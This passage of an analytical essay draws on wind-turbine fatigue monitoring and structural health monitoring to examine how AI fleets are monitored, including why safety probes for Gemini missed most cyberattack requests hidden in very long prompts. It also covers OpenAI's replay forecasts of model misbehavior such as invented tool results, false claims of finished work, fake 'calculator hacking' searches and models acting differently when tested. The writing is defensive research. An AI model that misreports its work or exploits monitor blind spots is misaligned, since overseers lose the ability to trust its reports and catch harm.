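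A cheap sensor's error can also differ from machine to machine. Chaar, Weijtjens and Devriendt (2026), in *Low-Frequency Fatigue monitoring using nacelle-mounted accelerometers*, measured how far the wind tilts each tower. The operator's staff had attached the sensors by hand, at varying angles, and the towers have a slight permanent lean. To correct for this, Chaar and colleagues used records from idle turbines in very light wind, when the load is close to zero, so any measured tilt must come from the mounting or the lean. They then fitted a straight line from tilt to bending load on two leaders and tested it on three others, where the average error was between 2.9% and 4.4% of the normalized load.

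Their check on fatigue was much smaller, covering one turbine for one week. The paper's conclusion gives a margin of error below 3%, but its results show an equivalent load (the constant load that would do the same damage as the real, varying one) that was 9% to 10% too high. In the public discussion of *Low-Frequency Fatigue monitoring using nacelle-mounted accelerometers*, one referee could not find where the 3% came from. Another asked for comparisons across more turbines and periods, because the farm has 33 turbines. The percentage error in damage is also larger than the error in load, because damage grows with the load raised to the power m. If m is 3, overestimating the load by 10% overestimates the damage by about 30%. The percentages from Santos and colleagues and from Chaar and colleagues are therefore not directly comparable with those from Noppe and colleagues, who measured errors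 in damage.

Simulation allows more control over how the turbines differ. *Lifetime extension for large offshore wind farms* (2017) modeled five turbines at different positions in an imaginary farm and recalculated their fatigue after altering the environmental conditions. It found that results from some positions could be used for others, but only for selected parameters and small changes in conditions. A simulation can include only the differences its designers thought of, so it can't reveal an unexpected one, such as a misaligned wind sensor.

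None of these studies compared its estimates with actual cracks. Chaar and colleagues explain that engineers consider it infeasible to find fatigue cracks in such massive, partly submerged structures. The field tests therefore show how well one turbine's data can reproduce another turbine's gauge readings. In an AI fleet, expert review has the same role as the gauges, so the comparison would not reveal any fault that the experts consistently miss.

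### Eight years on one turbine

The most informative test covers a single turbine over a long period. In *Interannual variability in fatigue damage estimation*, Sadeghi, Morato and colleagues (2026) used eight years of strain data from a 3-megawatt turbine in the North Sea. They built a damage table from one year of strain data alone, then combined it with the weather record for all eight years to estimate the turbine's average damage over the whole period. They could then compare this estimate with the measured average. They repeated this for 32 one-year windows, starting a new one every three months. The test used recorded weather, so it left out the further difficulty of forecasting it.

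Estimates that assumed the measured year was typical were off by as much as 30%. Some of the largest errors may have come from gaps in the strain record, which could leave winter or summer over-represented. Adjusting for wind speed usually reduced the error to around 10% or less. Earlier studies had suggested that nine or ten months of strain data might be enough to keep the error below 10%, but few had more than three years of measurements to check this against.

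Adjusting for more conditions didn't reliably help. For one sensor position, adjusting for wind speed alone reduced the standard deviation of the errors across the eight calendar years from 13% to 5%, but it was 5.8% when the table also included wind direction, turbulence and whether the turbine was operating. A more detailed table has more empty cells, which the analyst has to fill from a coarser one. Even when Sadeghi and colleagues compared only operating periods with similar wind speed and turbulence, a single year's average damage could differ from the eight-year average by about 20%.

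An operator with only one year of data wouldn't know any of this, and would probably estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap. This method draws records at random from the year's data, returning each one before the next draw, until the new dataset is as large as the original, and then recalculates the estimate. Sadeghi and colleagues did this 1,000 times for each year and used the spread of the results as the bootstrap's measure of error. The table compares this measure with the actual spread of the errors across eight windows.

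| Adjustment | Length of strain record | Spread according to the bootstrap | Actual spread of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 0.5% to 0.8% | 13% |
| Wind speed | 1 year | 0.4% to 0.5% | 5% |
| None | 2 years | 0.4% to 0.5% | 8% |
| Wind speed | 2 years | 0.3% to 0.4% | 4% |

With a year of data and an adjustment for wind speed, the actual spread was at least ten times what the bootstrap indicated. The 5% estimate of the actual spread is uncertain because it is based on only eight years, but in *Response to reviewers* (2026) Sadeghi and colleagues calculate a lower 95% limit of 3.3%, still far above the bootstrap's 0.4%.

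### Why resampling misses the change

The calm-and-storm example shows where the missing error comes from. A year contains 52,560 ten-minute records. If 10% of them are from storms, the leader has about 5,300 storm records. Suppose the damage rate in these records has a mean of 10 units and a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the mean is then only about 0.14 units, so the bootstrap interval for the target's yearly damage is about 2.75 to 2.85.

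Suppose a change to the control software raises the damage from a year of storm to 15 units, which raises the true figure to 3.8. Every bootstrap dataset still uses records from before the change, when storms averaged about 10 units, so all 1,000 recalculations give results close to 2.8. Collecting more records from the same year would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Drawing records one at a time also treats them as independent, although a single storm can span dozens of them. Drawing longer blocks would widen the interval somewhat, but the blocks would still come from the same year.

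Something like this seems to have happened to the real turbine. In *Response to reviewers*, Sadeghi and colleagues report that all the weather-adjusted tables from years 1 to 3 gave estimates that were too low, while those from years 5 to 8 gave estimates that were too high. This suggests that the damage done by a given kind of weather rose sharply around year 4. The increase was concentrated in two ranges of wind direction and grew with wind speed, while damage from the prevailing southwesterly winds hardly changed. Sadeghi and colleagues mention that structural changes and modified control systems can alter the relation between weather and damage over the years.

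A jump like this is also why a longer record only partly helps. A two-year window that spans the change averages the old and new behavior, but a window entirely before or after it is still unrepresentative.

The developer would miss the same kind of error if it resampled transcripts from a single month. Resampling whole deployments would be better because it would show how much the 200 differ from one another, but it would not show anything about next month's model or the other 9,800 deployments. Sadeghi and colleagues found the problem by repeating the entire estimate on different years. The developer could similarly leave out one month or industry at a time, estimate the fault rate for the omitted group from the rest, and compare the result with the experts' findings. The errors from this test would probably reflect the uncertainty better than a bootstrap, though they would still come only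 from instrumented deployments.

### What the method needs and whether AI fleets have it

The fleet-leader method works largely because the turbines share a design. Deployments of one model are even more alike in one respect, because their weights are identical, whereas two foundations of the same type may stand in different soils and depths of water. But turbines in a farm differ mostly in degree, while one AI deployment may be able to make payments and another only to summarize notes. The rate of payment errors could not be calculated by adjusting the rate of errors in summaries. The method should work best within groups of deployments that have the same tools and similar instructions.

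Engineers also know that load cycles cause fatigue and roughly how the damage grows with the size of the cycles, so they can measure wear long before anything breaks. This knowledge also helps them fill gaps in the data, since damage at a wind speed of 11 meters per second should be close to the damage at 10 and 12. No comparable law connects an AI deployment's conditions to its faults, and similar inputs can produce very different behavior, as Angell and colleagues found when they reworded harmful requests. Filling an empty cell from its neighbors is therefore much riskier for AI deployments.

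Every turbine records wind speed, one of the main drivers of damage. An AI fleet may have an equivalent for some faults. Failed tool calls are a plausible driver of false completion reports, and even lightly observed deployments log error codes. For leaks of private data, no routine measurement is an obvious equivalent. Routine measurements are also harder to calibrate in an AI fleet. Chaar and colleagues could correct each sensor because an idle turbine in light wind carries almost no load, but there is no moment when a developer knows that an agent's fault rate is zero. The developer could run scripted tasks with known outcomes in every deployment and see how the measurements respond, although they might respond differently on real work.

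Finally, a storm puts the same load on a tower whether or not anyone is measuring it, so the damage in the leader's table would have been the same without the gauges. In AI deployments, however, people may write different requests when they know that experts will read them, and a model may act differently if it recognizes a test. Fault rates from instrumented deployments would then describe behavior under observation, and reweighting them to match the conditions in the other 9,800 wouldn't remove the effect of observation.

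## Tests of detectors moved to systems they were not built on

A fleet leader helps an operator estimate how fast other turbines are wearing out, but owners of bridges and aircraft often need to know whether a structure is damaged now, and where. A detector that finds damage from sensor data has to learn from examples of damage, and for most structures there are none. Engineers have therefore spent years training detectors on one structure and testing them on another, and AI researchers have begun to do the same with probes.

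### Damage labels from another structure

Structural health monitoring means judging a structure's condition from sensors, such as accelerometers on a bridge deck. Many systems track natural frequencies, the rates at which a structure vibrates most readily, because a crack makes the structure less stiff and usually lowers them. An alarm trained only on healthy readings can flag anything unusual, but traffic, wind and temperature also change the readings. Such an alarm also can't identify the kind of damage it has found, which takes labeled examples. *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* (Zhang and Liang, 2025), a review of 68 studies, explains that labels are scarce because structures rarely fail in a way that anyone can measure or repeat, so most datasets consist mainly of healthy readings.

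Population-based structural health monitoring tries to fill the gap with data from other structures. According to *A Brief Introduction to Recent Developments in Population-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2020), its central question is what engineers can learn from a subset of structures that applies to the whole population. The answer depends on how alike the structures are. For nominally identical structures, such as turbines of the same design, engineers can fit one statistical model of healthy behavior, called a form, that describes both the typical structure and the normal variation between members.

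In one test, researchers simulated 19 slightly different copies of a laboratory rig made of eight masses joined by springs. They fitted the form to ten copies and tested it on the other nine and the real rig. It detected the most severe damage every time, including on the rig, and raised few false alarms, but normal variation between members tended to hide the mildest damage. A developer who sets one alarm level for 10,000 deployments would lose sensitivity in the same way. Fifty failed tool calls a day might be alarming at a small clinic but ordinary for the fleet, so a fleet-wide alarm would miss them.

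A detector can fail even on the structure it was built on if that structure changes. Gardner, Bull and colleagues (2022), in *Population-Based Structural Health Monitoring*, describe an experiment on the wing of a Gnat, a small training aircraft. Researchers imitated damage by removing inspection panels one at a time, then refitted them all with the same bolt tightness and repeated the sequence. Refitting the panels changed some of the vibration data more than removing one did, and a classifier trained on the first round failed on the second. A probe might have a similar problem after an update to a model's weights, because the activations it reads could change even if the model's behavior barely does.

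### Aligning two structures

Domain adaptation adjusts the data from two structures so that a detector trained on one (the source) works on the other (the target). On the Gnat wing, it raised accuracy after refitting to 100%, using labels only from before. A simple version, normal condition alignment, needs only healthy readings from the target:

1. Measure the mean and standard deviation of healthy readings on both structures.
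2. Express each new target reading as a number of standard deviations from the target's healthy mean.
3. Convert that number into the source's units and give it to the source's detector.

Suppose a healthy source bridge vibrates at 10 hertz with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a healthy target bridge at 20 hertz with a standard deviation of 0.2. A target reading of 19.4 is three standard deviations below the mean, which corresponds to 9.7 on the source. If the detector has learned that 9.7 means a crack, it reports a crack in the target. Without the conversion, 19.4 would be unlike anything in the detector's training data.

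Normal condition alignment assumes that the same damage shifts both structures' readings by a similar number of standard deviations. *Physics-informed transfer learning for SHM via feature selection* (Poole, Gardner and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 360 transfers between simulated structures. The detector had to recognize a healthy structure or identify which of nine springs was damaged. Without adaptation, its average accuracy on the target was 10%, the same as guessing among ten answers. Normal condition alignment raised this to 45%. Two more flexible methods, which also used unlabeled readings from the damaged target, did no better on average, improving accuracy for some pairs of structures and reducing it for others.

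The structures tested vary widely, so 45% is a large improvement, but it is still far too low for deciding which bridge to close.

### When borrowed data make a detector worse

Negative transfer occurs when using data from another system makes a detector perform worse. One cause is that an algorithm without labels from the target system can match the wrong groups of readings. Suppose two bridges, a source and a target, each produce one cluster of healthy readings and one of damaged readings. The algorithm could match the target's damaged cluster to the source's healthy one, and vice versa. The two datasets would then overlap perfectly, but the detector would misclassify every reading from the target.

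Gardner and colleagues show a less extreme case with simulated buildings of three and four stories. The four-story building can have damage on a floor that the three-story building lacks, so one group of its readings has no counterpart in the three-story data. When an algorithm set aside that group, it matched the remaining data and identified the damage every time. When it set aside one of the wrong groups, it matched damage on the second and third floors of the three-story building to damage on the third and fourth floors of the four-story building. The two datasets still matched more closely than they did when it set aside any other wrong group. A developer could make the same kind of mistake if some of the 9,800 lightly observed deployments had a fault that never occurs in the instrumented 200.

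A measure that predicted success before anyone attempted a transfer would reduce the risk. In the 360 simulated transfers, Poole and colleagues compared accuracy with two standard measures of how much the unlabeled readings from two structures differ. The correlations were 0.04 and −0.14, so neither measure was useful for predicting accuracy. A measure that also used the target's damage labels had a correlation of −0.91, but an operator with those labels would have little need to transfer a detector from another structure.

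The similarity of the two structures' mode shapes when healthy was a better predictor of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.82. A mode shape is the pattern in which a structure bends as it vibrates at one of its natural frequencies. Damage changes that frequency most when it occurs where the bending strains the structure most, so two structures with similar mode shapes should react similarly to a crack in the same place. When Poole and colleagues used this similarity to discard frequencies that behaved differently in the two structures, average accuracy rose from 45% to 58%, and to 61% when they also applied one of the flexible methods.

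Similarity ratings based on common sense can fail to predict how well a detector transfers. Hughes, Delo and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the value of positive transfer*, built detectors for eight laboratory models of aircraft and tried all 56 transfers between them. They rated the similarity of each pair by layout, size, and the stiffness and density of the material. With equal weights, the rating hardly correlated with accuracy. They then chose the weights that gave the highest correlation, and the weights for layout and stiffness fell to zero. This shows which differences mattered among these eight models, but it is weak evidence that the tuned rating would work on a ninth, because the team fitted and assessed it on the same 56 transfers.

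This is a reason not to assume that two deployments in a fleet are alike just because they serve the same industry. Comparing their unlabeled scores or activations would be easy, but a similar comparison failed for the simulated structures. It is also hard to name an AI equivalent of mode shapes, something measurable in a healthy deployment that indicates how a fault would appear there.

Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of whether a transfer helped. *A decision framework for selecting information-transfer strategies in population-based SHM* (2023) points out that a misclassification may lead to an unnecessary repair or, at worst, a structural failure. Hughes and colleagues assign 5 points to a correct classification, −5 to damage reported in the wrong place, −10 to a false alarm and −50 to missed damage. The expected value of information transfer is the average score with the borrowed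 data minus the average without it. *Quantifying the value of information transfer in population-based SHM* (Hughes, 2023) proposes predicting this value from mode shapes before deciding whether to transfer.

Suppose borrowed data raise a detector's accuracy from 70% to 80%. False alarms fall from 10% to 5% of verdicts and wrong locations from 15% to 5%, but missed damage rises from 5% to 10%. The average score drops from −0.75 to −1.75, so by the measure that matters to the owner, this is negative transfer despite the higher accuracy.

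### Intermediate structures and a few local labels

A detector may transfer better between very different systems if it is moved in small steps. Dardeno, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer learning via interpolating structures*, simulated a two-span bridge and a three-span bridge, then created 16 intermediate versions by gradually moving and strengthening the extra support. At each step, the detector labels the next structure's readings, and those labels train the detector for the step after. Direct transfer gave about 44% accuracy, which is what a detector would get by assigning the same label to every unlabeled reading. With all 16 intermediate bridges, accuracy was close to 100%.

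The study also tested transfer between two real objects. The "bridge" was an aluminum deck on three supports, and the "aeroplane" was the same deck with a fuselage attached and the middle support moved. The detector had to distinguish a healthy structure from two types of damage. Direct transfer with the study's better method was right 60% to 67% of the time, depending on the sensor. With four computer-modeled structures as intermediate steps, accuracy was 100% at six of the seven sensors and 36% at the seventh. The researchers then deliberately added a fifth modeled structure in a region where small changes in shape altered the vibrations abruptly. Accuracy fell to between 36% and 52% at all seven sensors, because errors at one step become training labels for the next.

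The near-perfect figures probably overstate how well the method works, since many of the test readings were copies of the same recordings with random noise added. A similar approach could fail in the same way with AI agents. Suppose a developer started with a meeting-notes agent and added tools one at a time until it resembled a payment agent. If one added tool changed the agent's behavior abruptly, the labels could be wrong from that point on, and later steps wouldn't reveal the error.

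A more dependable remedy is to collect a few labels from the target. In *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring*, Poole, Dervilis and colleagues (2025) built three laboratory bridges with supports in different places and imitated damage by attaching small weights. They cooled two bridges below freezing, which stiffened an ice-covered fabric on the deck. A detector trained on one bridge worked poorly on another. Alignment helped, but the detector still performed much worse than one trained on the target's own labels. They then had the system request labels mainly for readings it could not classify confidently.

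In transfers between the two cooled bridges, the system came close to a detector trained on every target label, though it requested labels for only 10% to 12% of readings. A system that started without the other bridge's data requested 23% to 32% and was no more accurate. A few labels for light damage also helped the transferred system recognize heavier damage before it had any readings of such damage from that bridge. With only 14 healthy readings from the third bridge to align the data, some runs still did worse than learning from that bridge alone. A poor initial alignment can also lead the system to assign high confidence to wrong classifications, so that it never requests the labels that would correct them.

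Fifty expert reviews from a new group of deployments might therefore improve a detector more than hundreds of extra reviews from the original 200 deployments. But if the system selects difficult sessions for review more often than others, the developer would need to weight the reviews to estimate prevalence, as with any sample drawn with unequal probabilities.

### From thousands of tokens to one verdict

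A probe is also a detector trained on one set of systems and used on others. Its source data are the labeled texts its builders collected, and its targets are the deployments it later monitors. After training it, the builders choose a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm.

The model produces a separate set of activations for every token, so the probe must combine many scores into one. This step is called pooling. The simplest version takes the average:

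score = (1/n) × Σ w·xⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, and w is the list of weights learned in training. The product w·xⱼ is the score for token j.

Suppose a probe raises an alarm when the average score of a prompt's tokens is above zero. If 20 tokens in a harmful request score 10 each and every other token scores −1, the average is 1.2 in a prompt of 100 tokens, so the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the request.

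An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns the weights. If each of the 20 tokens counts 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, the short prompt scores nearly 10. But the long prompt still scores about −0.8, because its ordinary tokens are so numerous that together they outweigh the 20. Another option is to average over every run of ten neighboring tokens and keep the highest result, which gives a score of 10 at either length. But a long prompt contains more runs that could score highly by accident. If each had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so, the probe would raise a false alarm on about 9% of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens, but on only 0.01% of those with 1,000.

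Every version of the probe needs the model's activations, which regulators and business customers usually can't read. They would need a simpler score that doesn't use activations, such as one from a small text classifier trained to reproduce the probe's outputs in the instrumented deployments.

Such a substitute repeats the probe's mistakes and adds its own. If the probe catches 90% of harmful requests and the substitute reproduces 90% of those alarms, the substitute catches about 81% of harmful requests. Close agreement between the two is also weak evidence of accuracy, because both can miss the same requests. In the invented fleet, suppose the probe runs in the 200 instrumented deployments and the substitute runs in the other 9,800. The substitute is then running in deployments it was not built on, after training on labels from a detector that may have been unreliable.

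### The Gemini probes on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and tested them on much longer prompts. For most probes, both the training data and the data used to set the threshold contained only shorter texts. The short attack prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens. The long prompts were mostly code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

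An attention probe missed 10% of attacks in short prompts and 88% in long ones. Training the same type of probe on long prompts as well reduced the long-prompt miss rate to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much because the saved activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. A new design, which keeps the highest attention-weighted average over any ten neighboring tokens, missed 3% without training on long prompts.

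Pooling seems to explain much of the failure. Kramár and colleagues also tested a probe that was trained with attention but used only the highest-scoring tokens when it ran. It missed none of the long attacks, so the token scores must have contained the signal. But it wrongly flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, while the ordinary attention probe flagged none.

Results on short prompts barely predicted results on long ones. The probes in the comparison missed between 8% and 15% of attacks in short prompts, but between zero and 99% in long prompts. One probe that missed only 9.5% of short attacks flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Poole and colleagues found something similar in their simulated structures, where detectors that were perfect on the source did no better than chance on the target.

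Classifiers that read only text can also fail on long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to look for attacks, missed 9% of them in short prompts and 6% in long ones, but the smaller and cheaper Flash Lite missed 11% in short prompts and 55% in long ones. A customer who has no access to activations and picks a small model to save money could therefore have much the same problem as the user of a failing probe.

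The study covers one type of misuse, and its long prompts were artificial. Many of its error margins are wide, so the ranking of the better probes is uncertain, but a rise from 10% to 88% is far too large to be noise. Kramár and colleagues also knew in advance that prompt length was a problem and designed their probes to handle it, which developers can't do for a difference that nobody has thought to test.

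### Changes that probes survived

Some other changes do little harm. The same model can produce slightly different activations on different servers, because computers round numbers to a limited precision and often process several requests together, which affects the rounding. Khatri (*Same Probe, Different Numbers*, 2026) trained 768 probes on three small open models to recognize positive film reviews or spam, then changed the precision and the number of requests processed together. When the probes read the end of the prompt, their accuracy moved by at most 0.47 percentage points, and 0.076% of individual verdicts changed.

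Larger differences appeared once the models began to write. A tiny rounding difference can change which word a model chooses, and that word affects the rest of the answer. With one common number format, changing only the number of simultaneous requests made a quarter of the answers diverge by the twentieth token. Where the texts had diverged, 12.9% of the probes' verdicts changed, compared with at most 0.15% where they still matched. Verdicts changed about equally often in each direction, so an estimate of prevalence would barely move, but a verdict about a single session at a hospital would be less stable.

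Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, changed the wording instead. Their models read a list that paired nouns with action words, then some irrelevant text, and had to recall which action went with a given noun. A probe read the answer from the activations, and the researchers treated disagreement between the probe and the model's output as a warning that the model was wrong. On six models, they fitted the probe once and then tested it with new vocabulary, new irrelevant prose or a different amount of interfering text. The warning identified wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did in all 18 combinations of model and change. When the researchers made two changes at once, the warning was still better on five of the six models.

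This comparison shows that the probe remained more accurate than the model's confidence. It doesn't show that the probe's error rate stayed the same, because both could have become less accurate. A developer needs that error rate to estimate prevalence.

Both studies used simple tasks. Their probes read the activations at a single token, so neither study tested pooling, the step that seems to have failed in the Gemini study. It is reasonable to expect a probe to work with different servers and new vocabulary, but neither result gives much reason to expect the same in a deployment whose prompts are a hundred times longer than the training texts.

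### From missed attacks to a wrong prevalence

A detector's alarms can be turned into an estimate of prevalence if its error rates are known. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let p be the true share of prompts that contain an attack, s the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flags. The share a of all prompts flagged is

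a = p × s + (1 − p) × f

and solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

p = (a − f)/(s − f)

If the result is negative, analysts report zero.

Suppose 2% of long prompts contain an attack. The failing attention probe catches 12.1% of these attacks and flags almost no harmless long prompts, so it flags about 0.24% of all long prompts. A developer who knows only the error rates on short prompts would use a detection rate of s = 90% and a false-alarm rate of f = 0.3%. The correction then gives (0.24 − 0.3)/(90 − 0.3), which is slightly below zero, so the developer would conclude that long prompts contain no attacks. With the correct error rates for long prompts, the correction would give 2%.

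The table repeats the calculation for other detectors in the Gemini study, again with a true rate of 2%.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged, short / long | Share of long prompts flagged | Estimate using short-prompt error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.3% / 0.0% | 0.24% | 0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 0.6% / 1.2% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
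| New design, trained on shorter texts | 3.0% | 0.7% / 1.2% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading text | 6.1% | 0.3% / 0.7% | 2.6% | 2.5% |

The detectors that catch nearly all long attacks overestimate the prevalence because they also raise more false alarms on long prompts than on short ones. The overestimate matters more when attacks are rare. If the true rate were 0.1%, the new design would flag about 1.3% of long prompts, and the short-prompt correction would give an estimate of 0.7%, seven times the true rate.

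An error in one group can be hard to see in the fleet's average. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 deployments send only very long prompts, the other 9,000 send short ones, and 2% of prompts in each group contain an attack. If every deployment uses the failing probe and the short-prompt correction, the estimate for the whole fleet is 1.8%, which looks plausible. But the 1,000 deployments with long prompts appear to be the safest in the fleet, so a developer who assigns reviewers based on alarms would hardly look at them.

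Reviewing only the flagged prompts would make the failing probe seem better than its replacement. Almost every long prompt that the failing probe flags contains an attack, compared with about 62% for the new design. Reviewers would see the difference in missed attacks only if they also read prompts that the probes did not flag.

If experts read 1,000 long prompts chosen at random, they would find about 20 attacks. The failing probe would have flagged two or three, instead of the 18 expected from its record on short prompts, so the failure would be obvious. But 20 attacks are too few to measure the new catch rate well, and it could plausibly be anywhere from a few percent to about a third. It would be safer to estimate the prevalence directly from the experts' findings, which give 2% with a 95% interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%.

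Those 1,000 prompts must come from the deployments that send long prompts. If no customer with such a deployment allows expert review, the developer can write test prompts instead, as Kramár and colleagues did. The measured error rates will then be reliable only to the extent that the test prompts resemble the customers' real ones.

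## Measurements of AI systems in actual use

A developer that may use its customers' old conversations can replay them to a new model instead of writing test prompts, which may not resemble real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They fed newer models ChatGPT conversations that people had held with older ones, used the rate of misbehavior in the replies as a forecast, and compared it with the rate after each newer model's release. Wind engineers had tested fleet leaders in much the same way.

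### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has four steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an automatic grader check the reply for each of 20 kinds of misbehavior.
4. After the release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

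Eleven of the 20 categories are forbidden or harmful content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, including false reports that a task is complete, which is the fault in the invented fleet. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four of OpenAI's GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. More than half are with the newest of the four, GPT-5.4.

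The grader is itself an OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, and any fault it consistently overlooks is missing from both the forecast and the later measurement. The replay stops after one reply, so it can't show how a user would have responded. In early experiments, longer simulated exchanges did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on March 6, 2026, just before the release. They made the replay more realistic and registered a revised set on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They made the forecasts for two earlier models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, retrospectively.

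### How close the forecasts came

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, covers only nine of the categories. Of the 13 larger changes in those nine, the replay predicted 12 correctly and the difficult prompts predicted seven.

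A high correlation is easy to get here, because some categories are more than 100 times as common as others and any forecast that can tell common faults from rare ones will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

The table shows seven of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

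| Behavior | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claims unfinished work is finished | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presents invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encourages emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
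| Uses the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best on the first row, where false statements about tools tripled and the replay predicted the increase almost exactly. It did worst on the last row, a behavior Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast.

Overall, the replay did no better than assuming that nothing would change. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score penalizes a forecast p, when the actual rate is q, by approximately

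q × ln(q/p) − q + p

For a given ratio of q to p, the penalty is proportional to q, so a threefold error carries 100 times the penalty for a fault that is 100 times as common. A few frequent faults therefore dominate the result. Without the category for invented facts, the replay would have scored better than the assumption of no change. The registered comparison had listed GPT-5.2's rate in that category as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, a copying error that made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. With the error, the replay appeared to score better on average, though not significantly.

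The replay was most useful for categories whose rates had changed substantially. It was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in 3 of the other 9. A developer can't know beforehand which rates will change that much, but it could investigate before release when the replay's estimate is far from the current rate.

Williams and colleagues also used an automated audit to search for kinds of misbehavior that nobody had listed. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it in the replays before that model's release. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new. They conclude that no new kind of misbehavior occurred in more than about 0.003% of conversations, which would be about 20 in the sample. This limit is looser than the rule of three would give because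 it only requires the audit to notice a behavior that appears ten times, but the evidence that the audit can do this comes from one fairly common behavior.

### Changed conversations and unfaithful replays

A forecast can fail because people bring different requests to the new model, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the live model works. After the release, Williams and colleagues could separate these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Let A be its misbehavior rate when replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, B its rate when replayed on its own, and L its live rate. Then

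A/L = (A/B) × (B/L)

The ratio A/B measures the effect of changed conversations, because it compares the same model under the same replay on two sets of conversations. The ratio B/L measures how far the replay departs from live use, because the model and the kind of conversation stay the same. The two errors can go in opposite directions and partly cancel.

Changed conversations are a form of covariate shift. An unfaithful replay has the same effect as conditional shift, because the model behaves differently even when the recorded conversation is the same. The replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the replay must account for a factor of at least eight.

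Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was generating replies with different software from the live service. They have since fixed this. The mismatch could plausibly have affected calculator hacking, because that behavior depends on the browser tool. A developer could easily make the same mistake when copying 200 deployments into a test environment.

The developer can check for this error before release by replaying conversations with the current model, whose live rate it already knows. For graphic violence, replays of GPT-5.2 gave 9.5 cases per 100,000 replies, while the live rate was 11.4. Raising the GPT-5.4 forecast of 11.5 in the same proportion gives 13.8, and the actual live rate was 13.7. This correction assumes that replay distorts both models' rates equally, which is often false. Across the nine categories for which the study gives these figures, the correction improves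 four forecasts, worsens four and leaves one unchanged. The typical error falls only from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4.

The period from which conversations are sampled also matters. Williams and colleagues sampled old conversations from a long window to cover more kinds of use. They later found that a typical category's rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt during those weeks may explain some of this variation. They now think the most recent conversations would have been a better choice.

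### Replaying agents that use tools

Agents are harder to replay than chats because their work depends on things outside the conversation, such as files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools by inventing plausible results.

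A test of simulated session endings drew on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model saw the real ending of a session next to a simulated one and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had no extra information, its endings fooled the judge 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of network services.

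This is encouraging, although the judge and the simulator were the same model, GPT-5.4, and a stronger judge might notice more. The sample also came only from sessions with a complete record of the code, which OpenAI had because the agents were working inside the company. A developer would need similar access to a bank's systems to replay the bank's payment agent as faithfully, and a lightly observed deployment doesn't provide that access.

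### Which fleet the rates describe

The 1.3 million conversations are a random sample of a filtered part of ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues left out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, all use through the API (the interface that lets other companies build on the model), Codex, employees, temporary chats, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. For technical reasons they also left out conversations with attached files. They studied only the "Thinking" versions of the models, which reason at length before they answer.

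The rates therefore describe people who chat with ChatGPT's reasoning models, allow OpenAI to use their data and don't upload files. None of the invented fleet's 10,000 deployments would qualify, since each is a customer's own installation. Because the sampled chats and the fleet don't overlap, no weights could turn these rates into an estimate for hospitals and banks.

Excluding conversations with attachments probably matters more than some of the other exclusions. A model asked to summarize an attached 80-page contract could easily claim to have read the whole document when it hasn't. If false claims of completion are more common in such conversations, the published rate of 259 per 100,000 replies is too low even for ordinary ChatGPT users, though the study provides no way to estimate by how much.

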